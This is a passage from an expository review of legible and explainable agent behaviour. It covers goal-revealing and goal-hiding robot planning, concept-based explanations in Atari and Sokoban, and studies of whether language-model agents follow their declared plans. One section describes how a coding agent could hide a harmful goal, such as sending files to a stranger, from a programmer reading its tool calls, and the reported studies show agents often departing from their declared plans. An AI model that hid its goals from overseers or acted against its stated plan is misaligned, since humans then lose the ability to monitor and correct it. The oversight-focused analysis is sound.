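The term "predictable" causes the most confusion. Dragan and colleagues call a movement predictable when the whole of it matches the observer's expectations, which is close to what the survey calls "explicable". The survey uses "predictable" to mean that the observer can tell what comes next.

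The grid shows how the two meanings differ. Suppose the observer knows that the robot is going to the left goal. There are five shortest routes, because the robot can take its one left step at any of five heights, and all five are explicable. Once the robot has gone left, only one shortest way to finish remains, so the rest of the route is predictable. A robot that began with one step down and one to the left would also have only one shortest way to finish, but its whole route would look odd because it would take seven steps instead of five.

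Chakraborti and colleagues expect explicability to matter less as people get used to a robot's habits. Legibility should remain useful, because even someone who knows the robot perfectly may not know which job it is doing. It is most useful while the robot is still acting, because the outcome often makes the goal obvious once the robot has finished.

### From movements to tasks

The same reasoning works for plans made up of separate actions. A kitchen robot making either tea or coffee has to boil water, fetch one ingredient and pour, and it can do the first two in either order. If it boils the water first, both drinks remain equally likely. If it starts by fetching a tea bag, which would be a wasted action if it were making coffee, the formula gives tea a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Fetching the ingredient first therefore reveals the robot's goal earlier without adding any actions.

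How much the observer learns depends on how they reason. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish an observer who expects only optimal plans from one who considers a goal possible as long as some plan for it fits what they have seen. When the robot fetches a tea bag, the first observer rules out coffee, but the second doesn't, because the robot could still go on to make it.

How clearly behaviour shows its goal also depends on what the observer can perceive. Someone in the next room who hears only the kettle can't tell which drink the robot is making, but if they hear a coffee grinder, they know it's coffee. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes earlier work in which the agent controls what the observer sees so that they recognize the right goal. Some planners in the survey look for a plan whose observations fit at most j goals, so when j = 1 the observer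 can identify the goal for certain.

People's expectations are harder to predict for tasks than for simple movements. It is reasonable to guess that people expect a simple movement to follow a short path, but they have very different ideas about how to tidy an office. Researchers have often assumed that the observer's model is the same as the robot's, or learned people's expectations from their feedback. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will be much use with a particular person.

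### Hiding a goal

A planner that can estimate what an observer will infer can also choose actions that keep the observer from inferring its goal. It then looks for a plan that leaves at least k possible goals, rather than at most j. For example, boiling the water first leaves two possible goals.

On the grid, a robot going to the left goal can hide its goal by moving up four times before it turns left. The probability of the true goal stays at 0.5 until the last step, and the route adds no steps. The robot can also mislead the observer by first stepping right, which lowers that probability to 0.12 but makes the route seven steps long. Sreedharan and colleagues score the two strategies separately. The deception score rises as the probability of the truth falls, and the obfuscation score rises with the entropy of the observer's beliefs, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally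 likely.

The survey calls these strategies "simulation" and "dissimulation", but its text and table use the words in opposite senses, so "hiding" and "misleading" are clearer.

Hiding the goal from someone who has a copy of the planner is harder. Suppose the kitchen robot boils the water first when making tea but fetches a cup first when making coffee. Either action fits both drinks, but an adversary can run the planner with each goal and learn that boiling the water first means tea. Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan secure if the planner would produce the same observations for all the goals it is trying to keep possible.

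A robot may also need to show its goal to one person but not another. The planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) accounts for several observers and uses an existing legibility formula to produce both legible and illegible movements.

The observer can't tell which kind of planner they are watching because, as Sreedharan and colleagues note, a movement that leads someone to a false conclusion looks the same as one that leads to a true conclusion. A person who sees the robot step left knows what the movement suggests, but has to wait to find out whether that is true.

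### Language models as stand-in observers

All of these planners need a model of the observer, and researchers have usually written it by hand. *SLOT-V* (2022) proposes learning it from labelled examples instead. Researchers could also describe the robot's behaviour to a language model and ask how a person would interpret it.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati tried this in 2024, in *Theory of Mind Abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*. They described robots in five settings and asked language models whether a human observer would find the behaviour explicable, legible, predictable or obfuscating. The models seemed to do very well at first, but their performance broke down when the researchers altered the descriptions in trivial or irrelevant ways.

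Those language models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Besch and Gerstenberg's later experiment had mixed results, but it tested whether language models could work out an unstated foil rather than infer a goal from behaviour.

A more direct test would show people and a language model the same movement, stop it after each step and compare the probabilities they give to each goal. The test should include some very strange movements, because Dragan and Srinivasa's program found paths that scored well with its formula but confused real viewers. A planner that searches for movements that lead a language model to give the goal a high probability could exploit that model's errors in the same way.

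### When the visible actions are tool calls

For a coding agent, the observer is a programmer reading a log of tool calls. Suppose she has asked it to deal with a failing test and wants to know whether it will repair the function or rewrite the test. Listing the folder, running the test and opening both files make sense for either goal, so the first call that clearly shows which one the agent is pursuing may be the edit itself.

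The agent could make its goal legible earlier by choosing calls that make sense for only that goal. For example, it could run the function on several inputs to find where the result goes wrong, which would be strange if it had already decided to change the test. It could also use several short commands instead of one long script, so the programmer sees each step before the next.

Applying the formula to such a log is difficult because nobody has specified how much effort to assign to each tool call. Reading a file takes so little effort that an unnecessary read is weak evidence of the agent's goal. If it counts as a detour of 0.1, it moves a probability of 0.5 only to 0.52. The list of possible goals may also omit the one the agent is pursuing, such as deleting the test, because the programmer didn't think of it.

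Hiding a goal, however, may be easy. An agent that will back up a folder and one that will send it to a stranger can both begin by compressing it. If the call that reveals the goal comes last, the programmer recognizes the goal only when the files are being sent.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest designing a robot's environment so that interpretable behaviour comes easily, and an agent's tools could be designed in the same way. If the agent had to use one tool to edit tests and another to edit the rest of the code, requesting the test editor would reveal its intention before any file changed. In the backup example, requiring the agent to name the destination before compressing a folder would also reveal its intention early.

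A coding agent can also write down what it is going to do, whereas robots often rely on legible movement because they have no convenient way to talk. The programmer can still check the agent's words against its actions. If the agent writes that it will repair the function and then asks to edit the test, the programmer has a reason to stop it.

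## Game-playing agents with no readable model: explanations built afterwards

The delivery robot's planning model consists of facts with readable names, such as "gate open", but a program that plays a video game often has no readable model. In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game in which a character collects treasure and avoids traps and enemies, the program may receive each game state as the raw bytes in the console's memory. A list of byte values would not help a user who asks why the character jumped over a skull rather than walking on.

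*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, describes a way to answer users in their own terms. The user proposes a foil, and a program learns just enough of a planning model to show what is wrong with the foil.

In their example, the character starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key. The agent plans to go down to the lowest platform, jump over the skull and go on to the key, at a total cost of 20. The user suggests two alternatives: walking left through the skull, or attacking it (an action the researchers added for illustration). Running both in the game shows that the first fails and the second costs more than 20. Replaying these alternatives for the user may not explain the failure, because someone who watches the character die may still not recognize which feature of the scene was responsible.

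### Finding the missing precondition

The user first lists concepts that seem relevant, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and supplies examples of states where each does and doesn't hold. The program uses these examples to train a classifier for each concept, which takes a game state and outputs whether the concept is present. C(s) is the set of concepts present in state s.

An action that breaks the rules or kills the character leads to a failure state. When an action fails, the explanation is a concept that is a precondition of the action but is absent in the current state. The program doesn't have the action's preconditions, but it can rule out any concept that is absent in a state where the action works.

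Suppose walking left fails, and four of the user's concepts are absent at that moment: "no skull on the left", "holding the key", "on a ladder" and "on the top platform". The program samples other states and tries walking left in each:

| State where walking left works | Concepts present | Candidates that remain |
|---|---|---|
| top platform | no skull on the left, on the top platform | no skull on the left, on the top platform |
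| lowest platform, far from the skull | no skull on the left | no skull on the left |

The program can now explain that walking left is possible only when there is no skull on the left. If several preconditions are missing, it names only one, because people prefer selective explanations. To explain what is wrong with a foil that runs without failing but doesn't reach the goal, the program adds a dummy final action that can be executed only in goal states.

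The samples come from random walks that start in states on the plan or the foil, so the answer is reliable only near those states. If an item on a later level made the character invulnerable, the program would have no samples showing that the character can walk through a skull safely.

### Finding a lower bound on cost

The second foil works but costs too much, so the program looks for a statement of the form "in states with these concepts, this action costs at least k". It estimates k as the lowest cost it has observed for the action in such states. In the example, attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's plan costs 20.

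A longer foil needs a lower bound on the cost of every step. In one version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, a push costs 10 while a switch is off, and every other action costs 1. Suppose the agent's plan costs 12, and the user proposes eight steps that include two pushes with the switch off. If the program ignores all concepts, it can establish only that each step costs at least 1, for a total of 8. With the concept "switch off", the bound on each of those pushes rises to 10 and the total to 26, which is more than 12. The program tries one concept per step before trying two, and stops as soon as the total exceeds the cost of the agent's plan.

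The lowest cost in a sample can't be lower than the true minimum, but it can be higher. If the program misses a rare state in which pushing costs 1 with the switch off, "at least 10" is false.

### How confident the program should be

A concept may survive the elimination by luck, and the classifiers make mistakes. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that explanations could easily confirm what users already believe, because users supply the concepts. The program therefore calculates the probability that each candidate is a precondition.

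Let q be the current probability for a concept, and f the fraction of all sampled states in which the concept holds. The program now finds a state in which the action works and the concept is present. If the concept is a precondition, it had to be present. If it isn't, the researchers assume that it is as common in states where the action works as anywhere else, so it would be present with probability f. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

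q′ = q / (q + f(1 − q)).

With q = 0.5 and f = 0.2, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

With a perfect classifier, a single state where the action works without the concept would reduce the probability to zero. Suppose instead that the classifier is wrong 1% of the time in either direction. If the concept is a precondition, the classifier reports it absent only by mistake, with probability 0.01. If it isn't, the probability of that report is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.794. The table follows one concept through four states in which the action works:

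| Classifier's report | Probability with a perfect classifier | Probability with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| before the first state | 50% | 50% |
| present | 83% | 83% |
| present | 96% | 96% |
| absent | 0% | 23% |
| present | 0% | 58% |

A mistaken report lowers a candidate's probability a lot but doesn't remove the candidate for good. The program drops a candidate only when its probability falls below a threshold (1% in the experiments). This matters because classifier errors had sometimes eliminated the correct precondition in Montezuma's Revenge and left no candidates.

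The calculation for costs is similar. A high-cost push with the switch off is weaker evidence about the switch if most pushes have a high cost anyway.

Sreedharan and colleagues checked their assumptions in Sokoban. In states where an action worked, a concept's frequency differed from its overall frequency by at most 1.8 percentage points. The corresponding assumption for costs was less accurate, with differences of up to about 11 points. The experiments also treated concepts as independent, although many of the concepts users listed described nearly the same thing. If two concepts always occur together, they get the same score, and sampling can't show which one matters.

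### Results on seven foils

The researchers tested four foils in Montezuma's Revenge, using ten concepts of their own for each level and the negation of each concept. The classifiers were 99.72% accurate on average.

| Foil | Missing precondition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| move right instead of jumping right | not on the rope | about 50% |
| go left over the edge instead of taking the ladder | not on the left ledge | about 50% |
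| walk left instead of jumping over the skull | no skull on the left | about 50% |
| move down instead of waiting (level 4) | no crab below | 86% |

The program found the expected precondition each time, using fewer than 500 samples. Its confidence can be as low as 50% even when every other candidate has been eliminated, because the formula raises a concept's probability very little if the concept holds in almost every state. The rarest of the original concepts held in 0.05% of states, so its negation held in 99.95%. Seeing that negation in 100 working states raises its probability only from 50% to 51%.

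The calculation also allows for the possibility that the right concept isn't on the list. Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book that if the list were known to be complete, the program could stop as soon as one candidate remained, since some precondition must be missing. Much of the remaining doubt is therefore about whether the vocabulary includes the right concept. A user who demanded 90% confidence would get no answer to any of these four questions, although the program had found the right answer to each.

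For Sokoban, graduate students unfamiliar with the research played the game online and listed concepts. Six students listed 25 distinct concepts for the version with the switch, and seven listed 38 for a version in which pushing from pink cells costs more. The researchers used 18 and 32 of these, mainly those that occurred often enough to train a classifier. The program again found the expected explanation for all three foils, with a confidence above 99% for both costs.

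These tests show that the search works when the vocabulary contains the answer and the classifiers rarely err. They can't show how often users' questions meet those conditions, because they used only seven foils, all chosen by the researchers.

### Studies with students

Twenty students saw a foil that failed and chose between two explanations, one that named the missing precondition and one that only identified the failing action and the state. Nineteen preferred the first. They rated its completeness at about 3.5 out of 5. The few who said what else they wanted mostly asked for more information about the model, such as which actions would have worked.

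Another twenty people compared an explanation of costs in terms of concepts with a list of each step's exact cost. The number who chose the concepts is 16 in the main text but 14 in the appendix. Sixteen of 20 would be good evidence of a preference (p ≈ 0.01 in a two-sided binomial test), but 14 would not (p ≈ 0.12). The paper's p-value of 0.03 matches neither count. Its p-value for the preconditions, 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, is lower than even a unanimous vote of twenty people would give, though the actual result of 19 of 20 is still convincing.

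In a third study, students played the version of Sokoban in which pushing the box fails unless the switch is on. After a failed action, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group read the missing precondition, while the other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen that most influence a trained agent. The highlighted area included the switch.

| Explanation | Participants | Seconds to finish | Steps |
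|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.8 ± 12.6 | 35.9 ± 9.7 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 ± 61.7 | 52.6 ± 11.1 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). The researchers had asked everyone to finish within three minutes, but the wide margin of error in the second group implies that some people took far longer, and they may account for much of the gap in time. The difference in steps, about a third, is probably more reliable. The researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants didn't confirm that they had looked at the explanation.

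### When the vocabulary lacks the concept

If every candidate is eliminated, the program reports that the concept list is incomplete. In the earlier example, if nobody had listed the skull, the three other candidates would all be eliminated after two samples.

The program can then ask the user for help. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest showing the user the state where the action failed next to one where it worked, and asking for a concept that is present only in the second. The program then shows more states where the action worked, until it has enough evidence or the user notices one without the concept. If the two original states are very similar, the user has fewer differences to consider. A saliency map could also direct the user to the relevant part of the screen, and the program would still test any concept the user proposed.

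This helps a user who overlooked a concept but not one who has never heard of it. To help the second user, the program would have to teach the concept and find a name for it, and the book identifies no general method for doing so.

An empty list is also an unreliable signal. A precondition may have the form "A or B", as when moving right works with either ground or a rope underneath. Neither concept is present in every state where the action works, so the program rejects both unless it adds "ground or rope" as a concept. If the right concept is missing but an irrelevant one happens to be present in every sampled state where the action works, the list isn't empty and the program gives a false explanation. The confidence calculation makes this less likely, but it can't detect a substitute that nearly always accompanies the real cause.

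*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) uses the term "vocabulary reconciliation" for the wider task, in which the agent must correct the user's model and also make sure that both sides have the necessary concepts and mean the same thing by them. Other researchers have tried to reduce the work this requires from users. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (2022) describes how to learn a classifier for a missing concept from its causal link to a known one. It assumes that the missing concept is rare and tends to persist from one state to the next. *SkillWrapper* (2025) describes a robot-planning method in which large pretrained models propose new concepts when the existing ones can't account for the data. The method keeps a proposal only if it improves the learned model.

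### Explaining the task and explaining the agent

The search for a missing precondition does not examine how the agent chose its plan. It tests the user's foil in the game and then samples the game. An agent that looked ahead and found that walking into the skull is fatal would get the same explanation as one that learned to press "jump" at a certain position on the screen, if both produced the same plan. In the Sokoban tests, the researchers produced the plans by playing the game themselves, so there was no agent whose reasons the explanations could match. The explanations in the third study were about the participants' own failed moves, so the study measured how well people understood the puzzle.

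One can therefore object that the method explains the task and not the agent. Sreedharan and colleagues reply that they assume an agent that reasons correctly over its internal model. If such an agent rejects a foil, the facts that make the foil fail in that model are also the reason the agent rejected it. They concede that an agent may not follow its model, so somebody would have to test whether it does. Otherwise, the explanation could lead people to trust the agent too much. They add that such a mismatch doesn't matter if the user only wants what the researcher Pat Langley calls a preference account, which explains why one plan is better than another, however the agent arrived at it. This could be useful when a person and an agent improve a plan together.

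Chakraborti and colleagues defend model-based explanations in a similar way in their survey, arguing that one can evaluate a plan without knowing how the algorithm found it. This argument works well for a planner, which searches the same model that the explanation describes. It is much weaker for a trained network, which may have learned a false model of the game or none at all.

The reply also doesn't cover bad decisions. The method explains why the foil is worse than what the agent chose. If the foil is as good or better, a footnote in the paper suggests that the agent could switch to it. Switching would be sensible, but it wouldn't tell the user why the agent made a mistake.

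Some agents learn a value for each action in each state, which is the total reward they can expect if they take that action. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) shows that no method can guarantee a correct account, after training, of what such an agent expects to happen from these values alone. In the paper's example, an agent can go up or down, and either way it then chooses between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1. Both first moves have a value of 2, so somebody who sees only that number can't tell which route the agent expects to follow.

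They solve this by keeping a record during training. Whenever the agent updates a value Q(s, a), the program makes a matching update to H(s, a), which stores how often the agent expects to reach each later state and action. If R lists the reward for each of these, then

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] · R(s′, a′),

where the sum is over all later states s′ and actions a′. The record is therefore consistent with the values that determine the agent's choices. This guarantee holds for agents that store their values in a table and start from zero, but not for neural networks, where it is only an approximation.

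An experiment by Yau and colleagues shows how the two kinds of explanation can differ. They trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. The agent stopped taking cards too early, and the record showed that it overestimated its chance of going over 21. Sampling the real game would have shown the true risk, which doesn't explain why this agent was so cautious.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes the same distinction in its definition of intention. An agent intended an outcome of its action if, judged by the agent's own beliefs, some other action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. In one example, a man who wants to kill his uncle runs over a pedestrian without realizing it is his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but that isn't why he drove as he did, so he didn't intend the death.

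A researcher can test whether the agent jumped because of the skull by removing the skull from the game. If the agent still jumps, the skull wasn't its reason, even though walking left would have been fatal.

Another approach is to build the agent around a readable model from the start. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) describes a game-playing agent whose explicit model, made up of named concepts and weighted rules, influences its actions. To check the model, a program starts the real game and the model from matching checkpoints, applies the same actions to both and compares the results. An explanation drawn from this model is more likely to give the agent's reasons than one fitted afterwards, although the checks mainly show whether the model matches the game.

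### Coding and browsing agents

Applying the method of Sreedharan and colleagues elsewhere requires an environment that a program can query many times, a vocabulary that contains the relevant concept, and actions that always have the same result from the same state.

A coding agent's environment can meet the first of these well. A program can copy the project, run a command in the copy, record whether it fails and then delete the copy. Suppose a programmer asks why the agent didn't run the tests before editing a file. The program runs the tests in a copy, and they fail to start. It then tries many variants of the project and finds that the tests start only when a certain library is installed. Random walks would be a poor way to produce these variants because most random shell commands do nothing useful. Somebody would have to choose sensible changes.

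The vocabulary is easier to handle than in a video game because a short script can check exactly whether a file exists or a library is installed. Many concepts therefore need no trained classifier, though others, such as "the code is easy to read", would still need one. Most commands also give the same result each time if the copy has a fixed clock and no network access, but some tests fail at random. For such cases, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest running the foil several times and explaining its best, worst or most likely outcome.

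Costs are harder, because nobody has defined them for most coding tasks. The agent that rewrote a failing test may have been able to repair the function instead. If that repair works in a copy of the project, the program has no missing precondition to report, and without costs it can't show that the repair was worse.

A live website is a much less suitable environment. The program can't return a shop's server to an earlier state, and it can't press "pay" 500 times to learn when payment works. Prices and page layouts may also change between attempts. Concepts such as "logged in" or "item in basket" are usually visible on the page, but the cause of a failure may be on the server, for example a limit on orders per customer. A private copy of the site would solve most of these problems if it behaved like the original.

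Even a perfect copy would only give an answer about the project or the shop. The library may be missing, but the coding agent may never have checked for it. To find out whether the missing library influenced the agent, somebody would have to rerun the agent itself with the library installed.

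## Language-model agents that write a plan first: the plan as text

Many language-model agents write a list of steps before they act. This declared plan looks much like a planner's output, so it seems natural to explain the agent's actions from it. If a language model controlled Fetch, the robot that has to tuck its arm before driving, it might write:

1. Pick up the block.
2. Tuck the arm.
3. Drive to the other location.
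4. Put down the block.

A planner would return the same four steps. If the user asks "why tuck?", the language model might answer "the arm must be tucked before driving" or "it saves power", and both sound reasonable.

An engineer with a planning model can find out which answer is right by changing the model and planning again. If she removes the preconditions that the arm is tucked and the torso is down, the shortest plan has three steps and no longer includes tucking the arm. Removing only the first isn't enough, because the robot would still have to lower its torso, and tucking the arm does that. The answer about power can be ruled out immediately, because no fact or cost in the model concerns power.

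If she has only the four written steps, she has nothing to change. The list mentions neither preconditions nor power, so it fits both answers equally well. If the language model had written "tuck the arm so that it is safe to drive", the text would support the first answer, but it still wouldn't show that the agent would have skipped the tuck if driving with the arm out had been safe.

### What the earlier methods need

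Besides the plan itself, the methods in the earlier cases draw on six inputs, though no single method needs them all:

| Input | What the methods use it for | Does a declared plan supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects | checking whether a plan or foil works | partly |
| Starting state | checking whether a plan or foil works | partly |
| Goal | checking whether a plan succeeds | partly |
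| Costs | comparing a plan with a foil, inferring a goal from behaviour | no |
| Alternatives | answering "why not that?" | rarely |
| User's model | choosing what to tell the user, or what behaviour they will expect | no |

The order of the steps hints at preconditions and effects, but a list has to order its steps even when the order doesn't matter. For example, "Boil water, fetch a tea bag, pour" doesn't show that the first two steps could be swapped but the third has to come last. The starting state appears only where a step happens to mention an object. The goal appears in the user's request and often again in the last step, but only as a phrase.

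A planner can produce alternatives on demand because the planning model defines every possible plan. A declared plan usually contains only one course of action. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, in which an agent that has to heat a tomato and throw it away writes one plan in case the tomato is in the fridge and another in case it is on the countertop. These alternatives cover different circumstances, so they don't help a user who asks why the agent preferred one course of action to another in the same circumstances.

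The list doesn't include costs or describe what the user believes. A language model can guess at both if someone asks, but its answer is then based on the guess rather than the plan.

One remedy is to have the language model first write out something like a planning model. Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, do this with two prompts. The first instructs the language model to list the relevant objects, the properties that can change, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the constraints, but not to propose a solution yet. The second instructs it to write a plan using only this written model. For Fetch, the written model should include the line "moving requires a tucked arm". A user who doubted the answer about power could check the text and see that it doesn't mention power.

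However, the second prompt only instructs the language model to follow what it wrote. Unlike a planner, the model could still tuck the arm by default. The list of things to write down also omits costs. Kumar and Rana report fewer broken constraints and unstated assumptions than with two common ways of prompting, but the evidence is weak because they rated selected examples themselves, on scales such as low, medium and high, and give no counts.

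In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) also argue that agents should keep a record of the task, tools and environment for developers to inspect. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave experiments to future work.

### Whether agents do what they declare

A declared plan could be useful even without these inputs, because it shows the user what should happen next. A tuck makes more sense to someone who can see that a drive follows. But this works only if the agent carries out the plan.

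Oota and colleagues tested whether agents do so, using three open-weight language models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) and four sets of tasks. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, Mind2Web and WebArena involve websites, and SWE-bench Verified asks the agent to repair faults in real software projects. The language model first wrote a plan, which the program added to the prompt. The agent then chose one action at a time in an ordinary loop, and nothing forced it to follow the plan.

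A rule-based checker removed any text that didn't describe an action and matched the remaining steps to what the agent did. It counted a plan as kept only if every step appeared in the declared order, though the agent could do other things in between. The table gives the percentage of DeepSeek-V4's plans that passed, by the number of steps in the plan:

| Tasks | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
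|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |

The zeros come from small numbers of runs. The other two language models show much the same decline. The lowest overall figure is 12.1%, for Gemma-4 on SWE-bench Verified, which is below the 22–45% range that the abstract gives for the three task sets other than WebArena.

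Oota and colleagues attribute the higher figures on WebArena to short plans, which they say average 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but their table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7. The table also shows that DeepSeek-V4 kept plans of 6–7 steps twice as often on WebArena as on Mind2Web, so something other than length must matter too.

Agents keep longer plans less often partly because one missing step is enough to fail a plan. An agent with a 90% chance of carrying out each step would keep 73% of three-step plans but only 35% of ten-step plans. DeepSeek-V4 kept 10% of its plans of 8–10 steps on Mind2Web, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Longer plans may go with harder tasks. The agent also had at most 24 actions per task, so some runs may have ended before the agent finished the plan.

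The checker is imprecise. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, a kappa of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker's agreement with each of them was about as poor (0.31 and 0.34). The wording of the plans may be part of the reason, since it is hard to say when an agent has completed a step such as "look around and identify the location of a pillow". If the checker sometimes overlooks a step, this too will count against long plans more than short ones. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but it seems safe to conclude that these agents often depart from their plans.

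A plan also can't explain actions it doesn't contain. In the tomato example, the agent opens the fridge, apparently finds no tomato, takes one from the countertop and goes to the microwave. It spends the rest of the run there, opening and closing the door, switching the microwave on twice and heating the tomato again, and never reaches the garbage can. A user would probably want to know why it kept using the microwave, but the only relevant step in the plan is to heat the tomato.

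These departures make the plan less useful as a warning system. A programmer who stopped DeepSeek-V4 whenever it left its plan would interrupt about three quarters of its SWE-bench runs. She would do better to watch for particular departures, such as editing the tests when the plan was to repair the function.

### When the program enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built four programs that impose a plan on the agent instead of only adding it to the prompt:

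- **Fixed:** the agent carries out the steps in order and never changes the plan.
- **Step by step:** the agent can revise the rest of the plan after each step.
- **Hierarchical:** one component divides the task into subgoals and hands them to others.
- **Search:** the agent writes several plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a language model picks the best attempt.

According to the abstract, enforcement nearly doubled the success rate on ALFWorld, from 0.48 to 0.92. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose from 0.36 to 0.44. Both gains are for DeepSeek-V4, with whichever program worked best on those tasks. The full results give a more complicated picture:

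| How DeepSeek-V4 used the plan | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.440 | 0.384 |
| Plan in the prompt only | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| Fixed | 0.556 | 0.372 |
| Step by step | 0.633 | 0.395 |
| Hierarchical | 0.840 | 0.442 |
| Search | 0.918 | 0.400 |

The 0.92 success rate on ALFWorld comes from the search program, which tried an average of 3.3 plans per task. Holding the agent to a single fixed plan raised success only from 0.480 to 0.556. Three attempts without a plan, with the same method of picking the best, reached only 0.526, so extra attempts don't fully explain the search program's lead. Dividing up the task or trying several plans seems to have helped much more than sticking to the first plan.

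On SWE-bench Verified, the agent did slightly better with no plan than with a plan in the prompt or an enforced fixed plan. It did best with the hierarchical program, which guarantees the order of the steps but not that the agent completes them. In the one repetition for which the paper reports step completion, the agent completed only about 2 of its 14 planned steps per task, so the higher success rate can't have come from carrying out the whole plan.

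The step-by-step program completed 100% of its planned steps on ALFWorld, presumably because it could rewrite the rest of the plan as it went. An agent can easily keep to a plan it can rewrite, but the user learns little in advance from the later steps.

A language model also rated the plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what the agent did with them. On ALFWorld, these ratings barely predicted success, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.18. The plans that DeepSeek-V4 received only in its prompt scored 2.84 on average, and the agent succeeded on 48% of the tasks. The search plans scored lower, at 2.53, but had a success rate of 91%.

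### Departures for good reasons

An agent can have good reason to deviate from its plan. If Fetch's arm is already tucked, the agent should skip the second step, but a checker that requires every step would count this as a failure to follow the plan. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, where a language model scores how well an agent followed its plan. An agent that had to replan can still get full marks by following the revised plan exactly.

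This is a good defence of the agent's competence, but a weaker defence of the plan as an explanation. If the agent departs from its plan without telling the user, the old plan gives a misleading account of what it is doing, even when the departure is sensible. Writing a revised plan first gives the user an up-to-date account and lets them ask what changed.

We can distinguish adaptation from losing track of the plan by checking whether the agent's departures from the plan depend on what it observes. Upreti and colleagues treat following a plan as a series of decisions about whether to repeat, skip or revise a step. They propose inserting different kinds of errors into the agent's tool outputs. An agent that adapts should correct a mistyped command but look for another approach if the tool can't do the job. An agent that has lost track of its plan would probably respond to both errors similarly.

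The closest experimental evidence is about coding agents that followed a plan somebody else had written. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs with four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The standard prompt told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code and check the change.

Their score for following the plan gives partial credit. It is the cube root of the product of three fractions:

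- the share of the planned phases that occur
- the share that occur in the right order
- the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned and unplanned phases together

An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has completed two of the four phases in order and done nothing else, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. An agent that goes through all four phases but writes the test before it finds the code scores (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91. Sorting actions into broad phases is much easier than matching them to free text. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program's.

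GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the fault. How it departed from the plan seemed to depend on how hard the problem was, which looks like adaptation. Overall, however, agents followed the plan more closely in runs where they solved the problem, perhaps only because easy problems leave time for every phase.

Liu and colleagues' experiments with changing the prompt are more informative. When they repeated the plan every five steps, the agents departed from it less and succeeded more often. Reminders would probably not have helped if the agents had mostly been leaving the plan for good reasons. The researchers suggest that a plan may lose influence as error messages and file contents fill the prompt.

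Without a plan, the agents still followed parts of the same routine, apparently out of habits from training, but they solved fewer problems. They did worse with a poor plan than with none. Removing a phase from the plan also made the results worse, even when the agents usually skipped that phase.

This last result suggests that a step in a plan can influence an agent that never carries it out. An agent might also have carried out a step even if the plan hadn't included it, so a log that matches the plan doesn't show that the agent acted because of the plan.

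We don't know how far these results apply to the most capable agents. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, and neither study tested the largest proprietary models of 2026. Those models may keep to their plans more closely or have better reasons for departing from them. Liu and colleagues also supplied the plans, and an agent may treat its own plan differently.

### What people do with written plans

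A user who reads a declared plan has to decide whether to let the agent go ahead. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this decision with 248 people and an assistant that carried out everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. One group of participants could edit the plan, a second could correct the actions one by one, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither.

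Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to the correct outcome. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5 and chose the tasks so that three initial plans were sound and three were flawed. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions. (The study reports how often trust matched the plan's rating, and the trust figures for the flawed plans follow from that.)

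| Task | Plan rating | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

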